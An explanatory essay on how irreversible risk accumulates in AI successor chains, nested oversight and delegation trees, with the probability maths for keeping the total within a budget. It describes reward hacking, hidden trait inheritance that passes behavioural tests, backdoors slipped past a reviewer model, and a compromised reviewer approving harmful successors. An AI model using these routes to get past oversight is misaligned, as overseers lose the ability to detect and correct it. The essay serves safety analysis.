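# Bounding the total risk of unlimited chains of AI successors and overseers

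## Successor agents, delegated agents and nested overseers

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to build, run and check other AI systems. A language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, can write the training code for a newer model. An agent, a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can split up a job and hand the parts to other agents. A trusted model can review the work of a more capable one. Researchers still control the process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026). However, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, credited AI with perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

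In a successor chain, each AI system builds, trains or approves the next. In nested oversight, a trusted weaker system supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. In a delegation tree, each agent hands parts of its task to several others, which may do the same. Any of these arrangements can continue without a planned end. If every step carries some chance of an irreversible loss, those chances accumulate. Can a chain with no last step have a total risk below 100%, and if so, what must be true of each step?

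### Training from judgements

A language model fresh from its first round of training only continues text. To make it useful, developers have it write two answers to the same request and ask a person, or another AI model with written instructions, which answer is better. With many such judgements in hand they train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, training adjusts the scores until the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B comes close to

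1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean judges are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A scores two points higher, judges prefer it about 88% of the time. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where a mechanical check exists, as for arithmetic or code with tests, developers can use it instead of a reward model.

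The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two ways it can go wrong. Reward misspecification occurs when designers give a system an imperfect or incomplete objective. Reward hacking occurs when the system exploits loopholes in the reward signal to score well while defeating the designers' intent. If the judges regularly accept confident but wrong answers as good, the reward model will score such answers highly and the trained model will produce more of them.

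Distillation trains a fast model to imitate the output of a slower or larger process. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the common terms "teacher" for the process and "student" for the model. For example, if a team of agents spends an hour on each question, a developer can collect their answers and train a single model to give similar ones immediately. The student learns the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

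### Why people cannot check all the work themselves

Some work is easy to check even if it was hard to do. A computer can verify a formal proof that took a mathematician years. Tomašev and colleagues place open-ended research among the hardest work to check, so the person who delegates it must either trust the result or put substantial resources into oversight.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of code to review. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Human reviewers' skill is also a limit. Anthropic's retrospective analysis found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which its engineers had missed. This supports using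 AI reviewers, but it also means that the engineers would be poorly placed to grade such a reviewer on the bugs they overlook.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AI systems virtually all the work of making their successors more capable and better aligned with what people want. This is the hardest case, and the one that matters most for a chain of successors. People cannot effectively check this work, and it is very different from the tasks they could have checked during training. Waiting to judge the work by its results is risky, because a successor with harmful goals might by then have caused the loss that checking was meant to prevent.

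### How a flaw travels down a successor chain

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of one link in such a chain. They gave four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 a small model not yet trained for chat, Qwen3-4B-Base, along with public data and computing power, but no research advice. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own finished version. On a second set of questions that the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

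Zhou and colleagues call this a weaker form of self-improvement. The builders were far more capable than the model they built, whereas the successor chains that cause concern are those in which models build more capable ones. The record of the work still shows how a flaw could enter a model and spread. The agents caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. They also copied partly trained models from one another within hours, and every new best result after hour 21 combined the training of several agents, so a fault in one agent's model could quickly reach the others.

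In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls, a harmless stand-in for a flaw, over ten generations of models. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out every output that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, had that copy write more numbers, and repeated the process. Only the first teacher was trained on text about owls. When asked to choose an animal, it mentioned owls every time. Its immediate students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts.

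When the researchers removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the first teachers. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made the original mention owls, even without the standard instruction. This result is more troubling for anyone who has to approve a successor, because an inspector who ran only the ordinary behavioural test without that instruction would have concluded that the trait was gone.

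The evidence is limited to one small model and three lineages, two of which the researchers selected because their teachers' outputs mostly survived the filter. Each generation restarted from the same original model, and ten generations are too few to show whether the trait slowly disappears or some of it remains permanently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that this hidden transfer does not appear when teacher and student come from different starting models. Switching models between generations might therefore stop the inheritance, but Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary language, instead of numbers, carried a trait between different architectures.

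### How a failure travels up through nested overseers

Suppose a company trusts model A and wants to use a stronger model B, then a still stronger model C. It has A check the programs B writes for backdoors, which are hidden faults that a particular input sets off. If A finds none, B then reviews C.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested single rounds of this game and three others with language models. In the backdoor game, one model had to plant a fault that survived the program's normal tests, and another had to flag it. They then calculated the chance of success over repeated rounds, assuming that oversight works only if every level works, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each level. Five levels that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

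A failure of oversight at the lowest level is worse than that multiplication might suggest. If B slips a backdoor past A and has harmful goals, B is now the trusted reviewer and can approve C whatever C does. Approvals at the levels above then carry no information. In a milder version, B may be honest but a poor judge, and approve a flawed C by mistake. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could compound or weaken errors, which their single rounds could not show.

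AI systems can also design the oversight. Anthropic set Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how close weak supervision could bring the strong model to its score when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of that gap, while two human researchers closed roughly 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A developer who relied on such a method would be using research done by AI systems to decide how far to trust them.

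### How errors spread through a delegation tree

A person asks an agent for a market report. The agent, acting as an orchestrator, sends one sub-agent to look up prices, another to read company filings and a third to draft the text, and each of these may recruit helpers. If every agent delegates to three others, a tree with four levels contains 40 agents and one with ten levels contains 29,524, while a successor chain of ten steps contains ten systems.

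Agents in such a tree pass misunderstandings down with their instructions and mistakes back up with their results. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as delegation chains lengthen, each agent may carry out any request that breaks no firm rule, so agents pass along a slight misreading of the original intent without challenging it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input. It adds that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at catching each other's errors.

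Delegation can cause problems when a sub-agent's report leaves out information. In the web-search tests of *Lost in Delegation* (2026), the orchestrator received only a sub-agent's final answer, without the record of failed page visits behind it. On questions where a website had refused access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 52% when delegation was optional and 54% when it was compulsory. The missing error messages may explain some of this gap, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

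Some errors don't spread down a chain of agents. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error at the first stage of pipelines three to seven stages long, where each pipeline is like a single branch of a tree. A failed tool call did not affect later stages, because the agent redid the calculation by hand, but contradictory outputs, polluted context and premature actions corrupted every later stage. Central checking also helps limit errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and found that agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

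### What counts as a failure

These multipliers concern wrong answers, most of which someone can correct. For an endless chain, failure has to mean an irreversible loss, such as a successor with harmful goals that can no longer be corrected.

The step risk, written p_n, is the probability that the chain fails at step n, given that it has not failed before. The total risk is the probability that it ever fails. After N steps the chance of having failed is

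1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N),

and the total risk is the value this approaches as N grows without limit. The formula does not require the steps to be independent. Because each p_n already assumes that the earlier steps went well, any dependence between steps shows up in the values of p_n.

The same chain gives very different totals depending on the event that a developer counts. The table uses invented rates, equal at every step.

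| Event counted | Chance per step | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| A harmful act | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| An uncorrectable successor | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A chain that is almost certain to produce a wrong answer within its first 20 steps could still be acceptable if people correct the answers. Harmful acts are harder to classify. Deleting a database is permanent only if no backup exists, so a claim about "harm" needs to specify whether recovery was possible. A low rate of wrong answers also doesn't establish a low rate of uncorrectable successors. A system could answer every test question correctly and still have a flaw that doesn't appear under the test conditions, as the owl experiment showed on a small scale.

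### A developer with a 1% budget

A developer might accept a total risk of 1% over the whole chain. This is the risk budget, and every successor uses some of it. To limit how much each one uses, the developer sets up a gate, a test or proof that a proposed successor must pass before anyone adopts it. If one proposal in twenty has a fatal flaw and the gate misses one flawed proposal in fifty, each proposal has a 0.1% chance of being fatally flawed and still passing, so ten proposals use almost the whole budget.

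Other industries usually cap risk per unit of time. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. A reactor exactly at its limit would take about a century to accumulate a 1% risk, longer than any reactor has run. A successor chain has no fixed end, and the time between successors can vary. At a constant risk of 0.01% per step, the developer's 1% budget lasts 100 steps, which is a little over eight years with a new successor every month, or about three months with a new one every day.

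Engels and colleagues describe the same effect as a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to one half. For a step risk of 0.01%, the half-life is about 6,930 steps, or 578 years at one successor a month and 19 years at one a day. Slowing the chain lengthens this time, but the total risk still approaches 100% for any fixed step risk above zero. To keep the total within 1% forever, the developer needs step risks that fall quickly enough for their sum to remain finite.

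## Adding up the risk of an unlimited number of steps

Each step multiplies the chance of having survived so far by the chance of passing that step, so the chance of surviving N steps is the product in the formula for total risk:

S_N = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N).

MIT's lecture notes *Conditioning and Independence* (2018) prove that the same multiplication works for infinitely many events, so the chance of surviving forever is the limit of S_N as N grows.

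The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each p_n is the chance that step n is bad in a chain that survived the earlier steps. Tests tend to measure something closer to the overall chance of a bad step, so a measured rate used in the formula may not hold for those surviving chains.

Statisticians who study the time until a patient dies or a machine breaks down use the same formula and call the step risk a hazard. Breheny's *Survival Data Analysis* gives the chance of failing at exactly step k as the chance of reaching that step multiplied by its hazard, or S_(k−1) × p_k. Adding these chances over all steps gives the total risk. Since S_(k−1) is never more than 1, step k adds at most p_k to the total.

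### Why the sum of the risks decides

A sequence of risks is summable if its running total stays below some fixed number, however many terms one adds. If the risk p_n at every step n is below 1, the chain has a nonzero chance of surviving forever exactly when these risks are summable.

MIT's proof uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log S_N is the sum of the terms log(1 − p_n). Two inequalities for the natural logarithm then tie each term to the step risk itself:

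- log(1 − x) ≤ −x for every x from 0 to 1.
- log(1 − x) ≥ −1.58x for every x from 0 to about 0.63.

If the step risks add up to infinity, log S_N falls without limit by the first inequality, so S_N falls to zero. If they have a finite sum, they must eventually all drop below 0.63. From that point on, the second inequality gives a finite lower bound on the logarithm of the product of the remaining factors, so that product stays above zero. Including the finitely many earlier factors keeps the whole product above zero, because no p_n equals 1. If some p_n did equal 1, that step would be certain to be fatal and would end the chain no matter how small the other risks were.

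The argument also gives limits that a developer can use. If R is the sum of all the step risks, then

1 − e^(−R) ≤ total risk ≤ R.

If the step risks add up to R = 1%, the total risk is between 0.995% and 1%, so a developer who allows only a small total risk can estimate it by adding up the step risks. If R = 3, the total risk is at least 95%.

The risk does not have to fall at every step. A chain could take a riskier step whenever it moved to a new design, provided that the risks of those steps also had a finite sum. But the risk per step cannot have a fixed minimum above zero. If every step carries at least a 0.001% risk from a source that nobody can remove, such as an undetected fault in the test equipment, the sum is infinite and the chain eventually fails with probability 1.

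### The union bound and the Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The upper limit on total risk is a case of the union bound. For any collection of events, the chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The events need not be independent, and the bound works with overall probabilities as well as with step risks. If a developer can show that the overall chances of failure at all the steps add up to at most 1%, the total risk is at most 1%, however the steps influence one another. The true figure may be much lower if failures tend to occur together, because the sum then counts the same outcome several times.

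The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas answer a slightly different question, which is whether infinitely many events in a sequence happen.

- **First lemma.** If the probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This holds for any events, independent or not.
- **Second lemma.** If the probabilities have an infinite sum and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

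The first lemma follows from the union bound. If infinitely many events happen, then for every n, at least one happens after step n. The chance of that is at most the sum of the probabilities after step n, which shrinks to zero as n grows if the whole sum is finite. The proof of the second lemma multiplies the chances that each event does not happen, which is valid because the events are independent.

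The Harvard lecture notes *Borel Cantelli* show that the second lemma can fail when events aren't independent. In their example, one random number is drawn between 0 and 1, and event n happens if the number is at most 1/n. The events' probabilities, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, have an infinite sum. But any number above zero exceeds 1/n once n is large enough, so only finitely many of the events happen.

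In a variant of this example, step n of a successor chain is fatal if the random number is at most 1/(n + 1). The overall chance of a fatal event at each step is then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If each step drew its own independent number, the chain would be certain to fail eventually. With one shared number, any chain that survives the first step survives all the others, so the total risk is 50%. The product formula gives the right answer in both cases because it uses conditional risks, which differ between the two. With the shared number, p_1 is 1/2 and every later p_n is zero. A developer who claims that a shared cause lowers the total risk needs evidence that the failures do share one.

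The first lemma can also mislead, because it allows a finite number of failures, and a single failure can cause an irreversible loss. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that screens an AI system's changes to itself, and requires the gate's false acceptance rates to have a finite sum. The false acceptance rate is the probability that the gate passes a proposal it should reject. In one place the paper concludes that such a system is "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. Its introduction is more accurate and claims only a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change. If the false acceptance rate were 90% for the first proposal and zero afterwards, the sum would be finite, but the gate would still pass an unsafe first proposal nine times in ten.

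The risk of a step is its false acceptance rate multiplied by the chance that the proposal is unsafe. Because that chance is at most 1, the step risks have a finite sum whenever the false acceptance rates do. If unsafe proposals become rarer, the step risks can have a finite sum even when the false acceptance rates do not.

### Four schedules

The table applies the product formula to four invented schedules of step risk.

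| Risk at step n | Sum of all risks | Survival after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | infinite | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(n + 1) | infinite | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 0.645 | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125%, … | 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

If each step carries a constant 1% risk, the probability of surviving N steps is 0.99^N, which drops below one half at step 69 and halves again about every 69 steps.

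In the second schedule the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the chances of passing each step are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When we multiply the first N of these chances, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving a 1/(N + 1) chance of passing all N steps. This approaches zero as N grows, so the unlimited chain fails with probability 1, even though the risk per step keeps falling towards zero and is lower than in the constant-risk chain from step 100 onwards.

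If those risks are squared, the chance of passing step n becomes n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². Most of the product cancels again, so the chance of surviving N steps is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which approaches one half as N grows. Nearly all of the risk comes early, and a chain that has survived 98 steps has only a 1% chance of ever failing. In the second schedule, the chance of eventual failure is still 100% after any number of successful steps.

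The fourth schedule halves the risk at each step, starting from 0.5%. The risks add up to exactly 1%, and the total risk is 0.997%. It is the only one of the four schedules that meets the developer's 1% budget. The third schedule also has a finite sum, but that guarantees only that survival is possible. To meet the budget, the sum must be no more than about 1%.

People who write about long-term risk sometimes leave out how fast the risk must fall. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What is existential security*, argues that humanity should set a "strict risk budget" for its whole future by bringing the risk per century down to a very low level and then continuing to reduce it gradually. He is right that the risk in each century need not reach zero, but gradual reduction doesn't guarantee a finite total. If the risk is 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so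 on, it falls forever, but its sum is infinite.

A slowly falling schedule can still look safe for a very long time. Suppose the developer's risk at step n is 0.5% divided by n. The total risk reaches only 6.9% after a million steps and takes about 10^60 steps to reach 50%. By the theorem, this chain must eventually fail, but the developer's immediate problem is that the total risk passes the 1% budget at the fourth step.

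Schedules that stay within the budget differ in how fast the allowed risk falls, which affects how much the developer must prove at each step. A schedule that allows a risk of 0.61%/n² at step n adds up to about 1%, as does the halving schedule. At step 30, the first allows a risk of about 1 in 150,000, while the halving schedule allows about 1 in 107 billion, which no set of tests could establish directly. A developer therefore has reason to prefer a schedule that falls only a little faster than necessary. Risks proportional to 1/n^a have a finite sum whenever a is greater than 1, but if a is close to 1, the early risks must be very small to keep the total within 1%.

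### The half-life of a constant-risk chain

Engels and colleagues derive their control half-life for nested oversight that a developer repeats at a fixed interval τ, with a constant risk p of permanently losing control each time. The chance of still having control at time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ),

and the half-life is

t_half = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

For small p, the half-life is roughly 0.69 τ/p, where p is the chance that a whole run of nested oversight, with all its levels, fails. Halving p doubles the half-life, and so does running the process half as often.

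Engels and colleagues call this p the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he and his colleagues had put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. If each monthly run of nested oversight has a 3 in 100,000 risk, the half-life is about 1,900 years, but the developer's 1% budget lasts only 335 runs, or 28 years. A risk that seems acceptable for a single test can be too high for a process that repeats without end, and someone with a small budget can underestimate it by looking only at the half-life.

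The closest evidence on whether real step risks are constant or falling comes from AI agents' failures at ordinary tasks, which are mostly recoverable. Researchers measure the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, which would make this length a half-life. One reason to expect this is that a longer task contains more steps, each of which could end the attempt. Under this model, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

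Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that later analyses fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. A value of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower value gives one that falls as the task goes on. One of those analyses put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best current models. Ord concluded that agents' hazards probably decline.

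Even so, survival falls to zero for every κ above zero, because (t/s)^κ grows without limit. At the measured κ = 0.6, the hazard shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so it has the same problem as the second schedule.

A falling hazard also makes early failures more important. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that take a person ten hours. With a constant hazard, it would complete 99% of tasks lasting just under nine minutes, but with κ = 0.6 it would reach 99% only on tasks lasting about half a minute. A developer who knew the half-life and wrongly assumed a constant hazard would overestimate how long a task could be within a 1% risk budget.

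The hazard may not decline within any single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a curve drawn across many tasks cannot separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a high constant hazard and half have a low one. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy, and the average hazard falls even though no task has become safer. The paper proposes running the agent repeatedly on the same task to test whether the hazard falls within it.

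Nobody can rerun a real successor chain to measure its risk if its failures are irreversible. A developer could rerun a simulated chain, or count near misses across several chains, but would then have to argue that the results predict the real risk. If failures or near misses become less common, each chain might be getting safer, or the worst chains might only have dropped out of the count.

### Delegation trees need a faster fall

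If every agent in a delegation tree has two delegates, the levels contain 1, 2, 4, 8 agents and so on, and level k below the top contains 2^k. If each agent at that level has a risk q_k of causing an irreversible loss, the union bound limits the total risk to

q_0 + 2q_1 + 4q_2 + 8q_3 + …

Many agents work at the same time, often from the same instructions, so their failures may be related. The union bound is convenient here because the developer can use it without knowing how. To get the exact total, the developer can put the agents in any order, take each one's risk given that no earlier agent in the order has caused a loss, and apply the product formula as before.

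For the sum to be finite, the risk per agent must fall by more than half at each level. If it falls by exactly half, each level has twice as many agents with half the risk each, so every level adds the same amount to the total. The next table compares three cases that all start with a 0.1% risk for the top agent, treating each figure as the conditional risk in the product formula.

| Levels | Agents | 0.1% per agent at every level | Halved at each level | Quartered at each level |
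|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 64% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| No limit | infinite | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |

A successor chain of ten steps at 0.1% each would have a total risk of about 1%. At the same risk per agent, a ten-level tree in which the number of agents doubles at each level would have a total risk of 64%. If the risk per agent halves at each level of the tree, each level adds about 0.1%, and the developer's risk budget runs out after ten levels. If the risk per agent falls to a quarter at each level, the levels add 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.2%.

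The total risk can still be infinite if the risk per agent falls by slightly more than half at each level. If the agents at level k each have a risk of 0.1% divided by both 2^k and k + 1, the levels add 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.033% and so on, which again has an infinite sum. The exact requirement is that the totals for the levels have a finite sum. With three delegates per agent, as in the market-report example, the risk per agent would have to fall to less than a third of its previous value at each level.

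There is little reason to expect agents further down to be so much safer. They may have smaller tasks and fewer permissions, which would help because an agent that can only read a price list has few ways to cause an irreversible loss. But they may also run on cheaper models and receive instructions that several agents have already reworded. A developer who cannot show that risk falls steeply can limit the size of the tree instead. If most agents do the work themselves, so that each delegates to 0.8 others on average, the expected number of agents in the whole tree is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If each agent carries a 0.1% risk, the total risk is at most 0.5%, even with no limit on depth.

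### Long chains, and chains of unknown length

Any real chain has a finite number of steps. If the developer knows the number in advance, it can divide the risk budget equally among the steps. A 1% budget allows 0.01% per step for 100 steps, or 0.001% for 1,000. The risk allowed per step then stays constant, so the developer can use the same gate throughout, and the limit on the last steps is much less demanding than under a schedule that keeps halving the risk.

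The budget still has to be small. Scrivens gives an example with a million steps and a budget of 1.0 for the sum of the false acceptance rates. If the developer divides the budget equally, each step is allowed a rate of one in a million. If every proposal were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%. If one in twenty were unsafe, the chance would be 4.9%, still well above the developer's 1%.

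Equal division fails when the chain continues past its planned end. A developer who planned 100 steps at 0.01% each and then continued to 200 would raise the total risk from 1% to 2%. The developer will be strongly tempted to continue, because the first 100 steps all succeeded. Looking only at the future, the developer might decide that a new 1% budget for the next 100 steps is as reasonable as the first. If the developer decides the same at every later review, each block of 100 steps carries a 1% risk, which is the constant-risk schedule again, with a half-life of 69 blocks.

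A summable schedule avoids this because it sets aside part of the budget for every later step before the chain starts. Wherever the chain stops, the total risk is within 1%, so the developer never has to predict its length. The risk doesn't need to change at each step, either. The developer could divide the budget among blocks:

| Steps | Share of the budget | Risk allowed per step |
|---|---|---|
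| 1–100 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 101–300 | 0.25% | 0.00125% |
| 301–700 | 0.125% | 0.0003125% |

Each later block is twice as long as the one before and receives half as much of the budget, so the allowed risk per step falls to a quarter with each new block. The developer would have to strengthen the gate only twice in the first 700 steps, and 0.125% of the budget would then remain for all later steps.

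A probability distribution for the chain's length can also help bound the total risk. If the chain has a 5% chance of ending after each step, for reasons unrelated to safety, it lasts 20 steps on average, and a constant risk of 0.05% per step keeps the total within 1%. But if people keep the chain running because its successors are useful, it will last longer than estimated, and the total risk can exceed the budget. Unless the developer can enforce a limit on the number of steps, the budget has to cover every step the chain might take.

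## Checking whether failures at different steps share a cause

A developer who claims that the risk at each step falls quickly enough needs a reason to expect this. One possible reason is that most of the danger comes from a single source, so little risk remains once a chain survives the first steps. The alternative is that each step brings a new danger.

### A 2013 argument about a billion self-modifications

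In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft paper on his work with a colleague, Herreshoff. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, and those agents do likewise, forming an idealised successor chain. Yudkowsky wanted no self-modification to add a significant "conditionally independent" component to the total probability of catastrophe, meaning a new risk that is present even if all the earlier modifications went well. In the comments he described the aim as a billion successive modifications without such a risk.

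The demand comes from the number of modifications. If each of a billion modifications carries an independent one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To keep that chance within 1%, each risk would have to be about one in 100 billion. Yudkowsky concluded that average scores on test problems were unsuitable for approving changes that could be catastrophic, and he looked to mathematical proof, where every step can rest on the same axioms.

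A commenter, probably the one Yudkowsky calls Jonah elsewhere in the thread, replied that the risks need only drop off fast enough. If they were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would be less than 2%. It would be about 1.11%, slightly over a developer's 1% budget, because the first step alone uses all of it.

Another participant then asked how the risks would drop off if they were "statistically independent". Taken literally, the objection fails, because independent events can have different probabilities. Suppose someone rolls a 100-sided die, then a 1,000-sided one, then a 10,000-sided one, and loses if any roll is a one. The rolls are independent, and the risks are the same as in Jonah's schedule. But it is still reasonable to ask what would make the risks fall. The participant could imagine people or weaker AIs solving a series of problems for the self-modifying system over a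 long period, but thought both the amount of help and the time implausible, and thought it absurd to claim to know either well enough to justify such probabilities.

This last point matters more than the one about independence. Under Jonah's schedule, the tenth step has a risk of one in 100 billion. Suppose a developer is 99.9% sure that the schedule is right, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the risk stays at 1% per step. After nine successful steps, the developer should put the risk of the tenth at about 1 in 108,000, almost all of it because the schedule might be wrong. But this doubt raises the total risk of the whole chain only from 1.11% to 1.21%, because every step shares the same doubt and it counts only once. The developer can therefore defend a low total even if they can't defend the schedule's tiny figure for a particular late step.

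Jonah offered the Chinese economy as a reason to expect falling risks. It stagnated for a long time, now grows much more reliably, and in his view will become even more stable. AI systems might similarly become better at keeping their goals, since a more capable system might make fewer mistakes when it builds its successor. However, a country can recover from a recession, while a chain of AI systems may not recover from a failure. The example also doesn't show how fast the risk would fall. If the risk at step n fell only as fast as 1/n, the chain would still be certain to fail eventually.

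### Jacob's proposal to balance each risk

A participant named Jacob suggested getting a long-lasting guarantee from a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Another participant, Benja, worked out a possible interpretation in which the AI has a quality score X between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which X never recovers. If the expected value of X never falls from one step to the next, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is at least the present value of X.

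X is never more than 1, and it is zero once the chain has failed, so its expected value at any later step is at most the chance that the chain is still running then. That expected value is also at least the current value of X, so a chain that starts with X = 0.99 has a total risk of at most 1%, no matter how long it runs.

Each risk then has to be balanced by a rise in X when the step succeeds. If a step has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, X must rise from 0.99 to about 0.992. A later step with a 0.8% risk would require X to rise almost to 1, which leaves practically no room for further risk, so X limits total risk much as the developer's 1% budget does.

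Benja thought, correctly, that the condition mostly restated the problem. The probability that the chain never fails, given everything known so far, is itself a quantity of this kind, so a suitable X exists whenever the total risk is within the budget. But the method doesn't provide a way to build a system that has one. Jacob replied that a restatement can still suggest approaches. For example, an AI could accept a risk only if it expected to learn something that reduced later risks by at least as much. A developer could use that rule to decide whether to run a risky trial of a new design, but would still have to estimate both the trial's risk and how much the trial would reduce later risks.

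### How one inherited flaw changes the total

Suppose the only danger is a flaw in the first model's goals that all its successors would inherit, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists. The chance that the current model has the flaw is 1% at step 1 and still 1% at step 50, if nothing in between would have revealed it. The total risk over 100 steps is also 1%, because every step involves the same possible flaw. Treating the steps as independent risks would give a total of about 63%.

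If the flaw is already beyond correction at step 1, all the risk falls there, as in the earlier example of one shared random number. If the flaw becomes irreversible only at a later step, the 1% risk is spread over several steps but doesn't grow.

Most chains would have both kinds of danger. If c is the chance of an inherited flaw and q is the new risk that each step adds, the chance of surviving N steps is

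S_N = (1 − c)(1 − q)^N.

The table shows a chain whose first step has a risk of about 1%, with different shares of that risk coming from the inherited flaw.

| Part from the inherited flaw (c) | New risk per step (q) | Total risk after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 63.6% | 100% |
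| 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Even if 99% of the risk has a common cause, the other 1% doubles the total within 100 steps and eventually makes failure certain. The developer therefore has to show both that most failures share a cause and that the remaining risk has a small finite sum over all steps.

New risks can arise even when nothing about a system is random. If a model with good goals fails disastrously on 1% of possible requests, those requests are fixed, but the developer doesn't know which they are. Each new kind of request therefore carries a nearly independent 1% chance of failure, and after 100 different kinds, the chance of at least one failure is again 63%. By contrast, the first model either had harmful goals or didn't, so that risk doesn't accumulate.

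A successor chain raises many separate questions of this kind, because each new model may have new training data, a different design and more demanding work. Software engineers often find that most of a new program's risk comes when they first switch it on. That pattern would help a developer who planned to run one model for years, but a successor chain has a new model to switch on at every step.

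### When shared causes make matters worse

Although a cause shared between steps limits the total risk, one shared between a model and its reviewer can remove the protection the reviewer was meant to provide. Suppose a proposed successor has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw and the reviewer misses one such flaw in 50. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the flaw, the chance of accepting a flawed successor is 0.02%. If the reviewer descends from the same model and has the same flaw, it may approve every flawed successor, raising the chance fiftyfold to 1%.

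This makes it hard to decide how often to change model families. If the developer stays with one family, an inherited flaw adds to the total risk only once, but the reviewers may have it too. If every successor comes from an unrelated family, a flaw is less likely to be inherited, but each new family may have its own. At 1% per family, the chance of at least one flaw over 100 changes is 63% before any review. The developer could instead keep the successors in one family and take the reviewers from another. This helps only to the extent that the two families differ, and models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

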